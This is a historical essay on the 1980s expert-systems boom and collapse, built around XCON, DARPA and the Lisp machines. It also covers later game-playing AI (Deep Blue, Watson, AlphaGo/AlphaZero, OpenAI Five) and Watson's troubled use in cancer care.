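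DEC tested XCON on 50 orders in late 1979. Six specialists found 12 errors, all easy to fix, and the company expected the program to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. But 50 orders were too few to include the unusual cases, and between May and December 1980 the factories reported problems with about 40 percent of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and reports of problems that did not exist. The first three were faults in the program, and they affected roughly a quarter of all orders.

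### What XCON saved

XCON improved, and nearly every article and textbook on expert systems cited it as proof that they saved money. According to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the saving from XCON at $25 million a year. Both could be right, since the larger figure covers two systems. Some popular histories give $40 million over six years, which is less than $7 million a year and is probably a garbled version of the annual figure.

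The difference matters because expert systems were expensive to keep running. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. At $100,000 each per year, a reasonable guess for the period, they cost about $6 million a year. That is a good investment if the savings were $25 million or $40 million, but hardly worthwhile if they were $7 million. The annual figures are more plausible, if only because DEC kept paying those 59 people, but they are the company's estimates of its own success.

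XCON was also an unusually favourable case. McDermott began with the task of configuring DEC's VAX computers, which he called "a perfect size". He had nearly started with the older PDP-11s, which had more than ten times as many parts and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. He thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. Companies that expected similar results from their own projects were generalising from a lucky choice.

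### The boom

Peter Hart, who left robot research to start an expert-systems company, recalled that new firms seemed to form at about one a week (quoted in Haigh). Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. Four start-ups led the market for tools and advice: Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. Professors founded or co-founded several of the new firms. John McDermott started Carnegie Group, and Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, including Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

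Expert-system companies mainly sold shells, which were inference engines with no rules in them. Stanford had made the first well-known shell, EMYCIN, by taking the medical rules out of MYCIN. In principle, a bank or an oil company could build an expert system by adding its own rules to a shell.

Most AI programmers wrote in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the time. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp quickly. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own versions.

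Governments added a good deal of money, largely out of fear of Japan. Japanese planners had met in 1979 to choose the country's high-technology goals for the next decade. The result was the Fifth Generation project, in which government, companies and universities were to make AI a reality by 1992. In 1983 Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless Americans spent heavily on expert systems. Feigenbaum had companies in that business, so he stood to gain from this spending. Phillips thinks the book was meant to scare readers into action and succeeded, although the fear of Japanese superiority turned out to be unfounded. J. Marshall Unger later argued that Japan's real motive for the project was that Western-designed computers handled its writing system badly.

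Britain began the Alvey programme, European governments set up a joint research scheme called ESPRIT, and American companies formed a consortium that funded Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down everyday knowledge. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985 and eventually spent about $1 billion, as planned. The programme's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, write that its planners wanted a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Few people in the commercial boom were promising anything so ambitious. DARPA justified the programme to Congress with nearer-term goals, including a self-driving vehicle.

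The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on large problems once computers were fast enough. This was a new form of the first-step fallacy.

### What the 1984 panel feared

At the 1984 AI conference, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the boom ends and self-driving vehicles "fail to roll". He did not expect this or even a milder version of it, but he wanted researchers to educate the public and discipline themselves to prevent it.

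On the panel, Roger Schank worried about big business. Exxon, Xerox, Hewlett-Packard and others had set up AI groups, but there were nowhere near enough trained people to staff them, so many of the members had simply read a book on AI. When these groups disappointed their employers, Schank expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the people at DARPA who understood the research. He is sometimes credited with the common theory that AI winters happen when gloom spreads from researchers to the press, the press alarms the funders, and research stops. But in the transcript that McDermott and colleagues published, he calls the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", because people had always believed computers could do more than they could, whatever the magazines printed.

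He also reported a remark by someone at the agency that it had more research money than researchers to fund. Companies were hiring the researchers. He described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park entirely for expert-system firms, because the developer believed that an expert system already contained everything a human specialist knew.

Others on the panel were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA forecast a shakeout among the hardware and expert-system companies, but thought the government would keep up its funding and probably increase it. When someone in the audience asked whether DARPA might drop its new speech research as it had dropped the speech programme of the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances at "nil". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter. He thought the real danger was the belief that a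 simple design could do anything if it ran faster and had, say, 30,000 rules.

John McDermott disputed the idea that disappointment makes people withdraw their money. He argued that a manager who expects a program never to make mistakes is better informed after seeing it make some, and that customers will keep trying as long as a fair number of projects succeed. But when a member of the audience asked for successful systems other than his own, he named several but couldn't say how much any of them saved.

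Ohlander was right about the shakeout but wrong about the money. Schank was right that the companies would be disappointed, though Haigh's history mentions no complaints from company presidents to the Pentagon, and DARPA had its own reasons for cutting AI funding. John McDermott was right that customers would learn from experience, but he did not consider that they might learn how much an expert system costs to maintain.

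### The cost of maintaining rules

Adding a rule to an expert system is easy, but predicting how it will behave alongside the others is harder, because each rule changes the memory that all the rest check. Suppose one rule moves a module to the second cabinet whenever the first is short of power, and another moves it back whenever its cable won't reach. Both rules are sensible, but on an order where both conditions hold, the program will move the module back and forth forever.

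A set of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere in this way, so 480 rules have 114,960 such pairs. XCON soon had many more than 480 rules.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (prototype) | about 250 | 31,000 |
| September 1979 | about 750 | 281,000 |
| Mid-1980 (after a rewrite) | about 500 | 125,000 |
| December 1980 | about 850 | 361,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 | 3.1 million |
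| 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million |

The rewrite shows how untidy a set of rules becomes when people add to it one correction at a time. McDermott's group cut about 150 rules by removing repetition and finding simpler methods. Another 100, which tested whether a subtask was finished, proved unnecessary, and a new version of the programming language eliminated the need for about 50 more.

Programmers elsewhere had similar trouble. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, describes rules that fire when they shouldn't, rules that run in the wrong order, and programs that are awkward to change. In a comment on *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's recollections on the Software Memories blog, someone who helped bring XCON into use at DEC wrote that the program went into an endless loop whenever McDermott added a batch of rules, and that people spent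 hours finding out why. The developers eventually gave the rules a kind of clock that made them run in a fixed order, although the main attraction of the method was that the engine would choose the order itself. McDermott remembered it differently, writing that new knowledge was straightforward to add once he had got it out of the specialists. A blog comment written decades later is weak evidence, but *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) also reports that the program was becoming steadily harder to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language designed to make changes easier.

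The number of pairs of rules exaggerates the problem, however. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, so a rule for assigning disk drives would rarely be active at the same time as one for laying cables, and most pairs could never interact. DEC's staffing supports this. The group responsible for XCON grew about fivefold, from 12 people in 1980 to 59 in 1989, when it also looked after the company's other expert systems. The number of XCON's rules had grown sevenfold by 1987, and the number of pairs more than fiftyfold. If the work had grown in proportion to the pairs, DEC would have needed over 600 people.

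Much of the work came from changes in the business, as DEC kept bringing out new parts and users kept asking for new things. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that XCON was less helpful than it could be because it added any parts missing from an order. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building it. But the factory assembled what it could from an incomplete order while someone asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a plan without the added parts. Ordinary software also has to keep up with such changes, but the people who change an expert system need to understand both its rules and its subject.

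Polit, who worked at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Nobody in the first maintenance group knew the language XCON was written in, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC then set up a training programme consisting of a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. DEC was a large computer company with long-standing ties to the AI laboratories, advantages that most buyers of expert systems lacked. These buyers had bought the systems to reduce their dependence on scarce specialists, but, as Haigh points out, they then had to hire scarce specialists of another kind to maintain them, at wages that the boom had driven up.

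### Empty shells

The start-ups made this worse by selling shells, which left customers to get the knowledge out of people and into rules, the work that made up most of the cost of an expert system. Senator, who compares the boom with the present one in language models, says that customers wanted a finished system that already contained the knowledge of their own industry. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program with about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. An analyst recalls in *AI memories* that he asked the company for something more serious, and it said it lacked the resources. He later thought he should have taken this as a warning about how hard the technology was to use.

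Phillips, who interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry, blames academic founders who had little management experience and never settled whether they were selling a product or advice. Their software often didn't work with customers' other systems, and they were slow to notice that offices were buying personal computers. Programs that worked well could still be of little use. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's day, so even a perfect diagnostic program saves little time. Several clerks may handle an airline reservation over several days, and they mainly need a shared database, so an expert system helps them only if it is closely connected to that database.

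Some customers still did well. American Express used an expert system to help with credit decisions, and airlines used them for scheduling and aircraft maintenance. At a small conference in 1984, someone from United Airlines said that its in-house fare-setting system was bringing in over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed this was a slip of the tongue, though others in the room took it seriously.

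The four leading firms survived the collapse, unlike the start-ups in Drew McDermott's worst case, which all vanished at once. They continued as small businesses in a market that people had once expected to be large. Carnegie Group lasted until a British company bought it in 1998, and Inference until its sale in 1999. Teknowledge closed some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

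### Lisp machines and ordinary workstations

The makers of Lisp machines failed for a simpler reason. Companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to engineers of every kind, so they had many more customers and could afford to improve their machines faster. If a specialised computer starts out three times as fast as its rival, and the rival doubles in speed every two years, the specialised computer loses its lead in a little over three years unless its maker can pay for a new design. From 1987, general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and sales of Lisp machines collapsed.

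Programmers were also rewriting rule engines in C, which ran on almost any computer, and DEC had begun moving XCON's engine off Lisp as early as 1980. Even a thriving expert-systems industry would therefore have abandoned Lisp machines. The machines' failure is not evidence of whether expert systems worked, but it eliminated some of the most visible AI companies just as customers were starting to have doubts.

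### DARPA changes course

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle. Strategic Computing's speech recognition work was going well, but other parts of the program had disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts reduced what the agency could attempt. That year Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought the agency should "surf" rather than "dog paddle", and he did not believe that AI was the next wave. McCorduck wrote that Schwartz cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's leadership swept Strategic Computing "under the carpet" and focused on high-performance computers for numerical work.

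Disappointment with AI was clearly one reason for this cut, so it fits the definition of a winter better than the American cuts of the 1970s do. But the cut also depended heavily on the judgement of one new official, and that judgement was partly about timing. The vehicle project and a related one at Carnegie Mellon, Navlab, laid much of the groundwork for later driverless cars, so the agency had given up on a goal that was achievable but a couple of decades away.

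### Was hype to blame?

Expectations for expert systems were certainly too high, but it is harder to say whether they caused the collapse. The best test is Haigh's comparison with relational databases, which store information in tables and let users ask for what they want without specifying how the computer should find it. Like expert systems, relational databases started from bold ideas that many people doubted, went through impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close links to universities. The inventors of both won the Turing Award. Yet relational databases became standard in almost every large company, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

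So a technology can succeed despite bold and disputed claims. Databases and expert system shells differed mainly in the work they required after purchase. A company could fill a database with records it already had, and ordinary programmers could learn to use it. To use a shell, the company had to find a knowledge engineer, take its best specialists away from their work for interviews, and repeat this every time the business changed.

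The comparison with databases is only one case, and expert systems were hyped more, since nobody claimed that a database could replace a doctor. Hype also did harm by leading firms to set up AI groups with people who had little training, and by helping to push up the wages of those who were trained. Without it, the market would have grown more slowly and had less far to fall, but firms would still have faced the upkeep costs.

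DEC was sceptical of XCON from the start, and the manager in charge of the configuration problem did not believe in the idea enough to pay for a prototype. McDermott kept expecting the caution to disappear, but it never quite did. He later thought the program had survived partly because it seldom did less than people expected, and so "never made any enemies". Low expectations helped XCON through a year in which 40 percent of its orders brought a problem report. A product introduced with a promise to replace the experts might not have survived such a year.

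*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises a 2008 account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who attributes the winter to three conditions that happened to coincide. The first was the US cut in AI funding in the 1970s, which he thinks took five to ten years to have its full effect because existing projects continued. The second was cheap hardware, and the third was that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems once they worked and turned to subjects where they had made less progress.

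The hardware argument fits the fate of the Lisp machines. There is also good evidence that people disowned the AI label. Schank told the 1984 panel that his new educational software had no AI in it, only ideas that came from AI, and a friend had replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?" Phillips took the title of her thesis from this habit, which meant that the field got little credit for the systems that succeeded but was still blamed for the failures. The delayed effect of the 1970s cuts is the weakest of the three explanations. Money was pouring into AI by 1984, and it's not clear how an earlier shortage could have caused a later collapse. The cuts may have left too few trained people, which would help explain the untrained AI groups, but membership of the main American AI society had nearly tripled in the mid-1970s.

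Senator sees several parallels with the boom in large language models, including excited claims, specialised chips and many company pilot projects that come to nothing. He describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, customers leave and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the excitement fades gradually and the technology becomes a component of other products. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did. He hopes for realism with language models but does not rule out explosion.

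Senator's comparison is useful on how companies buy technology, but it leaves out much of what went wrong in the 1980s. Language models learn from text, so nobody has to interview experts and write the rules by hand, which was the largest cost of an expert system. The chips they run on come from some of the richest companies in the world, which sell them in enormous numbers, whereas Symbolics sold its Lisp machines mostly to research laboratories. Senator notes both differences. However, a person could read XCON's rules and find the one that was wrong, which isn't possible with a language model.

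### How deep the slump was

The phrase "expert systems" peaked in the late 1980s, when it was as common in English-language books as "artificial intelligence". Its use then fell faster. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups, and groups inside companies found that the label no longer brought them money or respect. Universities changed more slowly. Haigh, who studied computer science at Manchester in the early 1990s, has seen no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. A 1991 model curriculum made AI one of ten subjects for every computer science student to cover. But research grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most. No Turing Award went to AI work from 1995 to 2010.

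South Korea is the most informative exception for understanding what caused the winter. Korean researchers had access to the same methods as Americans, with the same weaknesses, yet their field kept growing while the American one shrank. The failure of the technology alone therefore can't easily explain the winter, which seems to have depended at least as much on who was funding the field and what they had been promised. Haigh suspects that histories of AI, which are mostly about Britain and the United States, have missed other exceptions.

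Rule-based programs did not disappear even in America. In the 1990s companies called them "business logic", and they became important in network security. Oracle and its competitors built rules, which had failed as a separate product, into their successful databases. The programs still had their old weakness. A competitor recalled that the rule-based systems engineers tried for diagnosing computer network faults in the mid-1990s could give absurd answers to any problem slightly outside their rules.

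Researchers meanwhile looked for ways to avoid writing rules by hand. Around 1990 many turned to case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past problems and adapts their solutions. Judea Pearl's 1988 book described networks that represent how strongly each belief supports another and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Expert systems that attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions had usually calculated it from numbers that somebody made up. Pearl's method gave these calculations a sound basis in probability theory, and within a few years many researchers in both symbolic AI and neural networks had adopted probability as a common language.

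Strategic Computing also paid for one clear success, a program called DART that planned the movement of military supplies and troops. The Pentagon began using it in 1991, during the Gulf War. By a widely repeated estimate, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years.

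## What wins at chess, Jeopardy! and Go showed

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in May 1997, when AI conferences were still shrinking. IBM's Watson won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won at the board game Go in 2016. Many people saw these victories as the clearest sign that machines were becoming intelligent. Each machine won by a different method that relied on particular features of its game.

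### Deep Blue

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. He lost the rematch 3½–2½.

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and pruned the bad ones, much as chess programs had done since the 1950s, but on purpose-built hardware. Its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe a 30-node IBM computer with 16 chess chips per node, which together examined 200 million positions a second on average. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

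Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as the brute force people often credit. The same slides list chip speed as "secondary". The designers wanted the chip to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms to correct every known weakness of chess computers. The finished chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook with a clear line up the board, and the team tuned their values with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue also had a library of opening moves and tables of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left.

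Chess suits this approach. Counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead, and searching deeper catches many of the cases where the count is misleading. In Go, all the stones are alike, and the value of each depends on the shapes around it. A player also has about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Nobody managed to write a good scoring rule for Go, and Deep Blue's rules for judging king safety did not apply to it.

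### Watson

A *Jeopardy!* clue can be about almost anything. Contestants race to press a buzzer and lose money for a wrong answer, so they have to judge quickly whether an answer is probably right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports 2,500 different types of answer, such as country, film or president, in a sample of 20,000 past clues. The 200 most common types covered less than half the clues, so building a database for each type would not have worked. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

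Watson relied mainly on ordinary text. One clue in the sample asked for a maneuver, invented in the 1500s to speed up a game, that involves two pieces of the same colour. The category was chess, and the answer is castling. Watson handled such a clue in five steps:

1. It analysed the clue and picked out "maneuver" as the type of answer.
2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and extracted several hundred candidate answers.
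3. It put the more promising candidates into the clue in place of "this maneuver", and searched for passages that supported the resulting statement.
4. Many separate programs scored the evidence, for example on whether the candidate was a kind of maneuver, whether the dates agreed, and how closely the wording matched.
5. It combined the scores into a single confidence figure, using weights learned from old clues with known answers, and pressed the buzzer only if the figure was high enough.

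The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. Scoring the candidates could not produce a correct answer for the rest. IBM's previous question-answering program had got only 13 percent of clues right after four weeks of adaptation. In the 74 games Ken Jennings won in a row in 2004, he answered 62 percent of the clues and got 92 percent of those right.

In the televised contest in February 2011, Watson won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the other leading champion. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* records its most famous mistake. In the category "US Cities", it answered "Toronto", with five question marks to show its low confidence. A person would have ruled out a Canadian city immediately, but Watson treated the category as only one piece of evidence among many.

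*Jeopardy!* suited Watson because most clues ask for a fact that is already written down, often in several places. The team also had decades of past clues with correct answers, which it used to set the weights. IBM and the producers made the contest easier by excluding clues with pictures or sound, as well as categories that the host has to explain. Watson received each clue as text and was very quick on the buzzer.

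The Watson team, led by David Ferrucci, warned before the *Jeopardy!* match that a couple of games would be too few to measure how well Watson answered questions, because large bets could decide the outcome. In Axios' *Looking back at Watson's 2011 "Jeopardy!" win* (2021), Ferrucci said Watson was "making linguistic predictions" without any really deep interpretation.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by playing many random games from that point and counting the wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how these programs reached amateur level and then stopped improving.

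DeepMind replaced much of the randomness with neural networks. It trained one network on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. Another network estimated who was winning. AlphaGo used both to decide which moves to search, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo's network had rated very unlikely, and the program then played badly for several turns.

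AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, the program learned from self-play what AlphaGo had first learned from databases of games.

Later that year DeepMind removed the remaining features specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and outputs a list of probabilities, **p**, for the possible moves and a number, *v*, that estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

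As a simplified example of one round of training, suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and estimates *v* at 0.2, a slight advantage.

1. **Search.** The program follows, say, 800 lines of play from the position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. Move C proves better than it looked, so the program tries A 160 times, B 80 times and C 560 times.
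2. **Play.** These counts become new probabilities, **π**, of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The program draws its move at random with those odds. It chooses the opponent's moves the same way, until the game ends.
3. **Score.** The rules give the result, *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. **Adjust.** The training procedure changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖², and the next games use the new weights.

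The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the estimated result and the real one, which is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the player won. The second part compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. Here it is 1.83, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The last part discourages large weights (*θ* stands for all the weights, and *c* is a small constant).

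The procedure works because searching with the network gives better moves than the network alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate. At the start the network's weights are random, so its estimates are worthless. The only reliable information comes from finished games, because the rules give their results exactly, and that information has to spread backwards to earlier positions.

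DeepMind then ran 100-game matches against the best available programs.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | not possible | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but with 5,000 specialised chips generating the training games. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network steered the search away from most moves. It also found the twelve most popular human chess openings for itself. Chess players complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, which had little memory and exactly one minute for each move. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a longer match under fairer conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and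 lost six.

Go suits this kind of network, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board, because the rules of Go are the same everywhere. Chess is a worse fit because pawns move in only one direction and queens can cross the board in one move. The chess result is therefore better evidence than the Go result that the method is general. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the one trained on chess could not play Go.

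### The conditions behind the wins

All these games have fixed rules, and a player can tell at once whether it has succeeded. The machines also had plenty of material to practise on. A computer that knows the rules of chess or Go can simulate the game perfectly and generate as many examples as it has time for. *Jeopardy!* has no such simulator, but the machine that played it had old clues and a large library that contained most of the answers.

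Few jobs offer all of this. After the Jeopardy! win, IBM chose cancer treatment as Watson's most prominent task, which differs from the games on every point.

| | Chess and Go | *Jeopardy!* | Choosing a cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and complete | Fixed, with awkward clues left out | Guidelines that change and vary by country |
| Score | Win, draw or loss | Right or wrong, within seconds | The patient's survival, perhaps years later |
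| Practice material | Unlimited simulated games | Thousands of old clues with answers | Limited records in doctors' shorthand |

### Watson in cancer care

IBM worked with two American cancer hospitals on separate systems. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved its version after more than three years. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported on an audit that put spending at $62.1 million and found that the hospital had skirted its university's purchasing rules. Bad management was part of the failure, but Lynda Chin, who led the project, also described technical problems.

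Chin gave her account to the health news site STAT for an investigation that Scientific American published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Medical records were full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal writing styles, and her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract facts from them. The bigger problem was a lack of cases. Chin said even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to find the small groups who respond differently to a drug.

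The other system, Watson for Oncology, reached the market. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained it by entering the treatment they would prefer for each kind of patient. It did not learn from patients' survival. STAT's reporters watched three of the doctors and five IBM engineers work through cases of bladder cancer. For patients whose chemotherapy had failed, there was little evidence for any option, but the doctors still had to mark one as recommended.

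This was much closer to an expert system than to the program that won at *Jeopardy!*, and it needed the upkeep of an expert system. After nearly six years it covered seven types of cancer. The lead trainer told STAT that a conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with advanced lung cancer within a week, and that Watson could not keep up with such changes.

More than 50 hospitals agreed to use the system, but most of the research on it only measured how often it agreed with doctors. A Danish hospital found that it did so about 33 percent of the time and decided not to buy it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies, in which agreement ranged from 23.2 percent to 95.8 percent. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, advanced cancers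 and hospitals without access to the recommended drugs. Simple decision trees that followed published guidelines generally agreed with doctors more often, but they were tested in other hospitals and on other patients, so the comparison is indirect.

Average agreement rates also depend on what counts as agreement. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and found 82 percent agreement when either of the top two categories counted, but 53 percent when only "recommended" counted. In some places, doctors disagreed with Watson for reasons that had little to do with medicine. A Chinese study cited in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* found that cost was the main reason.

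Even perfect agreement would only have shown that Watson could copy existing practice. IBM had run no clinical trial to find out whether patients did better. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, told STAT that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either, but Watson's benefit was not obvious like a parachute's. Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia told STAT that Watson saved time and helped more patients get good care, but an oncologist in Florida said it had told him nothing he didn't already know.

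In 2018 STAT reported on internal documents in which Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments for invented patients. *IBM pulling the plug on Watson AI sales for drug discovery* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2019) attributes these errors to a different product, which IBM stopped selling in April 2019 because of weak demand. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The buyer's announcement lists databases and imaging software but not Watson for Oncology (Francisco Partners, 2022). The sale closed that June, and the business became a company called Merative (Becker's Hospital Review, *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data assets*).

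Watson's failure in medicine resembles the collapse of expert systems on a small scale, but it did not cause an AI winter. By the time MD Anderson gave up on Watson, investors were backing deep learning, a different technology.

### Dota 2 and Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018 two video games still seemed too hard for the methods that had worked for Go. One was Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five in which each team sees only part of the map and a match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI, the American AI company that took on the game, counted around 20,000 moves per match by its program, against roughly 150 in a game of Go, and at least 8,000 possible actions at every step. With so many moves, the result of a match gives almost no guidance about which ones mattered.

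OpenAI still used self-play, but it also gave its program, OpenAI Five, points during each game for things like collecting gold and killing opponents. In August 2018 the program lost two matches to professional players at the main annual Dota 2 tournament. In April 2019, after more training, it beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters, so OpenAI Five had mastered a reduced version of Dota 2.

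Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game, is difficult for nearly the opposite reason. It is a simple one-player game, but the score stays at zero until the character has climbed down a ladder, swung across on a rope, jumped over a skull and reached a key. A program that learns from its score has nothing to learn from until it does all this by accident. If reaching the key takes ten correct decisions in a row, and random play gets each one right a quarter of the time, the program will succeed about once in a million attempts. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that played more than half of 49 Atari games at or near human level but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

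Late in 2018, OpenAI beat the average human score by rewarding a program for reaching unfamiliar screens. Weeks later, Uber's AI laboratory announced Go-Explore, which kept a list of the places it had reached, went back to a promising one and explored from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points, roughly nine times the average human score. A version with some hand-written knowledge about the game averaged over 650,000, and its best runs beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

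Critics fairly objected that Go-Explore returned to earlier places by reloading a saved copy of the game, which a robot cannot do in the real world. The laboratory later built a version that returned by playing. But both games were beaten within about a year of seeming out of reach, so anyone who took them in 2018 as evidence of a lasting limit was mistaken. Both programs still practised under game conditions, with an exact simulator and a score.

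### Moravec's paradox and Mitchell's fallacies

Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is fairly easy to make machines match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. In his explanation, seeing and moving draw on a billion years of evolutionary experience encoded in the brain, while deliberate reasoning is a recent addition, "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People therefore underestimate the skills that come to them without effort.

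The conditions behind the game wins explain much of the same pattern more simply. Checkers has exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games an hour. A robot learning to clear a table has to handle objects that nobody has described to it, and it breaks things while it practises. These conditions also explain why machines did not beat the best Go players until 2016. Go is hard for people, but it was also hard for machines until somebody worked out how to generate the practice they needed. The paradox is a useful warning, but it does not predict which tasks machines will master next, since plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

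In 2021 Mitchell listed overlooking this paradox as one of four fallacies that lead to overconfident forecasts. Her example is a claim by Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. She also quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who objected to DeepMind's description of Go as one of the most challenging domains and gave charades as a harder game for AI. Charades requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking, and in 2021 no machine came close to playing it.

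Mitchell mainly argues against the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Admirers called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had described this first-step fallacy in the 1960s. Mitchell thinks common sense is the obstacle that this belief leaves out.

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is the use of "wishful mnemonics", Drew McDermott's 1976 name for labels such as UNDERSTAND that programmers give parts of their programs. These labels encourage everyone, including the programmer, to assume that the program does what the label describes. McDermott suggested calling such a routine G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that it understood anything. One of Mitchell's examples is an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care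 texts in seconds. Chin's team at MD Anderson found that Watson had trouble interpreting patients' records.

The fourth is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, and so could exist in a computer without a body. It is less relevant to the games, which can be played without a body.

A later result in Go supports Mitchell's doubts about what narrow success shows. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 90 percent of its games by getting KataGo to surround a group of stones with a ring and then leave the ring open to capture. Yet amateurs could beat the winning program. One of the researchers, an amateur, learned the trick and beat a similar top program in 14 of 15 games. A moderately good human player would have seen the danger to the ring, but KataGo's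 superhuman results against normal opponents had hidden this weakness.

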